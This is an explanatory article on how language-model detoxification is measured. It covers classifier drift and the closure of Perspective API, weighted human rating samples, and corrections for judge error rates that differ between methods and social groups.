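These shares could rise even if the filtered model did not mention the groups more often, because filtering removes other flagged text. The share for "gay" rose about sevenfold. Assuming that flags were independent, the total number of flagged texts fell about threefold in the 20-token samples and eightfold in the longer ones, so the number with "gay" probably stayed about the same or increased while most of the others disappeared. Welbl and colleagues warn that lowering the scores further might only make a model avoid such topics, without making it less toxic to readers.

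The worked example assumes that specificity stays the same, but the filtering results suggest that detoxification can change it. With either filter, only 1% of non-toxic prompts produced any continuation that was flagged as toxic. Flagged continuations therefore made up at most 1% of all continuations, so the false-positive rate could not have been 2%. A filter can reject harmless texts along with toxic ones, particularly if its classifier and the grader make similar mistakes.

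Sensitivity can also change, because detoxification tends to remove the obvious insults first and the remaining toxic text may be harder to detect. If sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.40 in the example, a model with 1% toxic output would have a measured rate of 2.4% instead of 2.8%, and the method would look better because the classifier missed more of the remaining toxic text.

### How papers in 2026 measure detoxification

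Many detoxification papers in 2026 still depend on one automatic scorer, and several, including *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, have replaced Perspective with Detoxify, which can run on a researcher's own computer and will still be available after Perspective closes. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and they quote a warning in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A method that mainly stops a model swearing will therefore tend to do well on Detoxify.

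*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses Detoxify as its only automatic toxicity scorer, but adds a small human evaluation. Its method estimates which attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another, contribute most to toxicity. It then shifts their output towards the pattern that polite paraphrases produce. An earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), makes the same kind of shift but chooses heads by how accurately their output predicts whether a text is toxic.

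The researchers tested CausalDetox on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, using prompts from three sources. Two of these sources, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, contain many hostile statements without swear words. In one example, the prompt claimed that women should submit to their husbands. The unmodified model called this their natural role, while the model with CausalDetox called the idea outdated. Neither continuation contains an offensive word, so a word list would score them the same. Only a classifier that takes meaning into account could score the second as less toxic.

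Two of the paper's authors rated LLaMA-3-8B's output for 60 prompts, 20 from each of the three sources, without knowing which method had produced each text. The table compares their average verdict, where 0 is non-toxic and 1 is toxic, with the mean of Detoxify's published scores for the same model on those sources.

| | Human rating | Reduction | Detoxify | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.240 | | 0.341 | |
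| ITI | 0.203 | 15% | 0.274 | 20% |
| CausalDetox | 0.184 | 23% | 0.254 | 26% |

Human ratings and Detoxify scores gave the same ranking of the methods and showed reductions of similar size. Detoxify did not steer the model, so this is a cleaner test than using one classifier both to steer the model and to score its output. However, Wang and colleagues did use Detoxify scores to help choose how many heads to change and how strongly.

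The human ratings are too few to confirm the ranking. CausalDetox differs from the unmodified model by about three texts in 60, and from ITI by about one. The raters disagreed on 13% of toxicity verdicts. The published averages also don't quite fit the description. With two yes-or-no ratings for each of 60 texts, each average should be a multiple of 1/120, but none of the three is, even allowing for rounding.

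Fluency should be measured separately, because incoherent text can score low on toxicity. On prompts from the third source, ParaDetox, changing 72 heads in LLaMA-3-8B at twice the usual strength lowered the Detoxify score from 0.323 to 0.011. GPT-4o-mini's fluency rating, on a scale from 0 (gibberish) to 2 (fluent), also fell from 1.28 to 0.45. A comparison based only on toxicity would have ranked this nearly incoherent version first. Wang and colleagues chose gentler settings for their main results.

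## How should detoxification methods be compared fairly?

Papers on detoxification often copy the scores of earlier methods from previous publications instead of recomputing them. This is fair only if the classifier has stayed the same. In early 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues tested whether Perspective API had changed by using it to rescore old text.

They first rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%. Some changes corrected obvious mistakes, such as the score of 0.87 for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club", which fell to 0.01. Another 232 prompts became toxic, and the largest increases were for prompts with rude words, such as "They have made assloads of animated shorts" (0.14 to 0.60).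 The newer version was probably the better classifier, but its scores meant something different from the old ones.

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 37 models in the HELM benchmark when it was only about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, but there were 24 changes in rank, because a model that moves several places also shifts the models it passes. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

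They also rescored the output of UDDIA, a method that adjusts a model during generation to reduce both toxicity and social bias. Within months of publication, the expected maximum toxicity of the same text fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. A new method that produced identical text would have appeared to beat UDDIA's published score by 9.6 points. UDDIA's paper had taken its baseline scores from an earlier publication. When all the methods were scored with the same version of the classifier, UDDIA did worse relative to those baselines than its paper had reported.

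### New scores with old prompt labels

Researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. According to Pozzobon and colleagues, most studies score new continuations with the current classifier but keep the prompt labels from 2020. The current classifier classifies about 10,000 of the prompts labelled toxic as harmless. Harmless prompts tend to produce less toxic text, so they lower the average toxicity score for the "toxic" group.

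Suppose 12,000 prompts are toxic under both versions of the classifier, 10,000 only under the old one, and 77,000 under neither. A model produces a toxic continuation for 80% of the first group, 40% of the second, and 30% of the third.

| | Old prompt labels | New prompt labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 62% | 80% |
| Non-toxic prompts | 30% | 31% |
| All prompts | 37% | 37% |

Relabelling the prompts raises the results for both groups, although the text and the overall rate stay the same. Pozzobon and colleagues saw such an increase with real models, mainly for toxic prompts. Researchers who keep the old labels can still compare their own methods with each other, since they test them all on the same prompts, but they cannot compare them with results from a paper that used new labels.

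### The closure of Perspective API

From January 2027, researchers will no longer be able to compare old and new detoxification methods by rescoring their outputs with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access or larger quotas in February.

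Hartmann and colleagues surveyed research that depends on Perspective and found 241 papers. Of these, 83 test Perspective itself as a baseline, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 use it to study online discussion, 29 use it to filter training data and 18 criticize it. One researcher sorted the papers by hand. A language model used as a check matched the researcher's decisions 97% of the time on which papers to include, but only 80% of the time on how they used Perspective, so the total is more reliable than the breakdown.

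They also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and recorded the time of each query, because Perspective has no public version number. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but no text, so users must get the original text elsewhere, and some social media posts may have disappeared.

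With the archive, researchers can label the RealToxicityPrompts prompts consistently and compare a new classifier's scores with Perspective's on the same text. It cannot score the output of a new detoxification method. Agreement with the archive is not evidence that a new classifier is accurate, because the classifier could be matching Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison.

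### What could replace it

For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. They list ten requirements for a successor and conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two, which are a citable version and a clear statement of what the tool measures. Detoxify keeps Jigsaw's definition and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind its "latest" label. Results from guard models are repeatable only if researchers save the prompts they used.

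These faults matter to different degrees. Researchers can still compare four methods fairly using a hosted service that changes every few months if they score all the output on the same day, though others may be unable to repeat the result. A saved classifier that treats every swear word as toxic gives repeatable but unfair results. Hartmann and colleagues did not test any successor against their requirements or estimate what one would cost.

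Newer evidence supports using language models as judges of toxicity. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compared seven detectors on posts from Reddit and the Chinese site Weibo about otome games, a genre of romance game. The table shows three of the detectors.

| | Weibo, F1 | Reddit, precision | Reddit, recall | Reddit, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
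| OpenAI Moderation | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Judging from the published figures, about 4% of the Reddit posts were toxic. On that basis, Perspective wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless posts and DeepSeek-V3 less than 1%. This difference matters a lot when toxic text is rare. DeepSeek-V3 still missed 43% of the toxic posts. The test used posts from only one community and included no model output, and OpenAI's service was built to detect policy violations such as harassment and self-harm, not mere rudeness. DeepSeek-V3's public weights solve the version problem in principle, but many research groups cannot run a model with 671 billion parameters.

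### Score all the saved text together

In a fair comparison, researchers collect each method's saved continuations, or generate them again from released code, and run each classifier over all of them in one session. Pozzobon and colleagues advise against treating a method as safely comparable unless its authors have released its output. Troshin and colleagues partly followed this approach. They rescored three earlier methods with the current Perspective model and put the remaining baselines, for which they had only older scores, in a separate chart.

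Researchers should test every method with the same number and length of continuations, the same treatment of unfinished sentences and the same threshold, and should score the text either with or without the prompt for all of them. Cut-off words alone might account for most of the flags on a strongly detoxified model. Researchers should report these settings and fix them before seeing any results. Two lengths, two ways of ending the text, scoring with or without the prompt, and three thresholds already give 24 possible comparisons, and someone could pick the one that favours their own method.

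Comparisons should also report small details of the counting rule. HELM counts identical toxic continuations of a prompt only once but still divides by all five continuations. A model that wrote the same insult five times would have a toxic fraction of 20% on that prompt, while one that wrote five different insults would have 100%.

Detoxification methods should also be compared at similar fluency. Troshin and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for another language model to predict. At a steering strength of 200, RAD-V and the version of RAD-Q trained on labels had almost the same toxicity according to Perspective, but RAD-V was more fluent, with a perplexity of 15.0 against 25.3. At a strength of 100, the RAD-Q model's perplexity was 14.8, close to RAD-V's at 200, but its expected maximum toxicity was higher than RAD-V's, at 0.143 against 0.115.

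### Use two classifiers that had no part in the method

At least two classifiers should score each method's output. Neither should have been used to select the model's training data, steer its output or tune its settings, because the method may have learned to satisfy a classifier used in these ways. The two classifiers should preferably be trained on different data. One should receive the prompt as well as the continuation, with an instruction to judge only what the continuation adds, so that it can detect when the continuation agrees with an insult in the prompt.

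A paper comparing detoxification methods should report each classifier's results separately. For RAD-V at a strength of 50, the toxicity probability was 1.4% with Perspective and 9.7% with the RoBERTa classifier, and an average would describe neither result. If the classifiers rank two methods differently, researchers should not rank them until people have read a sample of the generated text.

When a language model is used as a judge, its instructions and any processing around it are part of the classifier. In *TriEval*, Srikantha and colleagues gave a response a fixed toxicity score of 0.05 if it contained an expression such as "I can't", "harmful" or "inappropriate", and sent only the rest to Claude Haiku. "Your work is worthless and your clothes are inappropriate" would get 0.05 without the judge reading it. The pipeline is therefore a word list for some responses and a context-aware classifier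 for others. All four models refused every prompt, and Srikantha and colleagues attribute the differences in scores to the wording of the refusals, so the resulting ranking provides little information about toxicity.

### Have people rate a weighted sample

People should then rate a sample of each method's continuations, seeing the prompt but not which method produced the text. When toxicity is rare, a simple random sample wastes most of their effort. If 1% of a model's output is toxic, a sample of 2,000 texts would contain only about 20 toxic ones.

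It is more efficient to sample high-scoring texts more heavily and correct for this afterwards, as Welbl and colleagues did. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. A classifier's risk score raises an item's chance of selection but is never used as a label. Every item keeps some chance of selection, and each selected item is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so the classifier affects the estimate's precision without biasing it.

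Suppose a classifier flags 2,780 of a method's 100,000 continuations. People rate 500 of the flagged texts and find 144 toxic, then rate 1,500 of the others and find 3 toxic. The estimated number of toxic continuations is

2,780 × 144/500 + 97,220 × 3/1,500 ≈ 801 + 194 = 995,

or about 1.0%. The margin of error is roughly 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for a random sample of 2,000. The three toxic texts among the unflagged ones account for a fifth of the estimate, so a sample of flagged texts alone would have missed that part entirely.

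Measuring the classifier's errors requires the same weights. By raw counts, the classifier catches 144 of 147 toxic texts, a sensitivity of 98%. With the weights, its sensitivity is 801/995, or about 80%.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Once sensitivity and specificity are known, a researcher can work backwards from the observed toxicity rate to the true one:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

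*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. With an observed rate of 2.78%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate is 0.0078/0.78 = 1.0%, the same as the weighted estimate. The formula is useful when a researcher measures the error rates on one set of texts and applies them to another, but it adds nothing when they come from the text under study.

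The formula applies to the toxic fraction because the error rates describe single continuations. Toxicity probability is a share of prompts, so correcting it would require error rates for whole sets of 25 continuations.

The result can also be negative. With a specificity of 0.968, harmless text alone should produce an observed rate of 3.2%, so a lower observed rate gives an estimated true rate below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to measure how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, sets such results to zero. For a detoxified model, a negative estimate more often means that the specificity is slightly wrong than that the model is perfect, so reporting the interval as well is better.

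Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertain the corrected rate is. Let r be the observed rate among n texts and t the corrected rate. If people labelled m₁ toxic and m₀ harmless texts to estimate the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp, the variance of t is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

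When toxicity is rare, t² is tiny and the middle term dominates. With 100 toxic and 100 harmless labelled texts, the 1.0% estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. With 10,000 harmless texts, the margin is still 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling ten texts of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels, nearly all of which would go to harmless texts here. But the weighted sample had a margin of 0.25 points with 2,000 labels, so it makes better use of people's time when a model is strongly detoxified.

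A near-zero rate from a judge with low sensitivity can still bound the true rate if the sensitivity is known, although *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on transaction agents, argues that such a rate is uninformative. If a judge that catches a fifth of toxic texts flags none of 1,000 independent continuations, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. But the judge could catch far less than a fifth of the toxic text that remains after detoxification, and no formula can recover the true rate if the judge catches almost none of that text.

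### Why error rates cannot be shared

Lee and colleagues prove that the correction works when the share of positive cases changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a text is truly positive. A researcher could then measure the error rates once and use them for every method. Detoxification probably breaks that condition because it tends to remove obvious insults first. Classifiers also make different mistakes on text about different groups.

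In this invented example, methods A and B have the same error rates as the unmodified model (0.80 and 0.98), and groups 1 and 2 share their average specificity (0.97).

| | Method A | Method B | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Observed rate | 3.1% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 2.6% |
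| Corrected, shared error rates | 1.5% | 2.0% | 4.5% | −0.5% |
| Corrected, own error rates | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Method A produces more toxic text than method B but appears less toxic, and correcting both scores with the same classifier error rates slightly widens this false gap. The two groups receive equal amounts of toxicity, yet the observed ratio between them is 2.5, and the same kind of correction makes one group appear to receive all of it. Only corrections that use separate error rates for each method and each group give the right answers.

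This also happens with real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models judge Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals for the first judge.

| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
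| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 |

The shared correction gave an estimate further from the truth than no correction, and the right answer was well outside its interval. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the formula's denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by such a small number magnifies errors, so using separate rates for each model gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the average human label for each model and adjusts it by how the judge's verdicts differ between the labelled sample and the full set. Its estimate put the correct model ahead but overstated the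 lead.

Fiedler studies exam answers, but the same algebra applies to toxicity. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models. A significance test on the difference in error rates is not enough alone. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the test showed no clear difference in error rates, yet applying the same correction to all the models gave Qwen a significant lead.

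### Report differences between groups with their uncertainty

A comparison of social groups should give each group's toxicity rate, plus the difference and ratio between the rates, each with a confidence interval. If 20 of 1,000 continuations about one group are toxic and 10 of 1,000 about another, the ratio is 2. Even if the texts are independent and the labels are perfect, the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, so the data are compatible with no difference.

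Continuations of the same prompt resemble each other, so the real interval is wider than one that treats them as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles the same problem with a bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For toxicity, a program would draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the continuations of each, draw new values for the classifier's error rates from the range the human labels allow, and compute the corrected ratio. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios would form the interval.

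Akyürek and colleagues propose a table with a row for each set of prompts and generation settings, a column for each classifier, and a column for human ratings of a sample. Researchers would fill in the table before and after applying a detoxification method. Readers could then see whether the gap between groups shrinks across the table or only in one cell.

### What it costs

Estimating a separate error rate for each method and group is expensive. Four methods and six groups make 24 combinations. With 2,000 labelled texts per combination and three raters per text, that requires 144,000 judgements, which few research teams could pay for. Comparing two methods on two groups takes a sixth of the work and is more useful than producing 24 estimates that are too imprecise to rank the methods.

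Rating toxic text also puts raters at serious risk of lasting psychological harm, according to research cited by Pozzobon and colleagues. Weighted sampling gives raters fewer texts to read, but a larger share of them are toxic. In the example above, raters read 2,000 texts, 147 of them toxic. A random sample with the same margin of error would need about 6,100 texts, but only around 61 would be toxic. A project should therefore budget for rater breaks and support based on the number of toxic texts as well as the total.

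Language models can take over part of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that using one made Pinterest's process about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review, with decisions of comparable quality. They validate the model against the majority vote of three people before using it, and people keep checking samples afterwards. They watch especially for false positives, because violations are rare.

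A hosted toxicity classifier can change while researchers are still comparing methods. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and score it again each time they add a model. If the control scores have changed, researchers must rescore the outputs of every method tested earlier, which they can do only if they kept the generated text.
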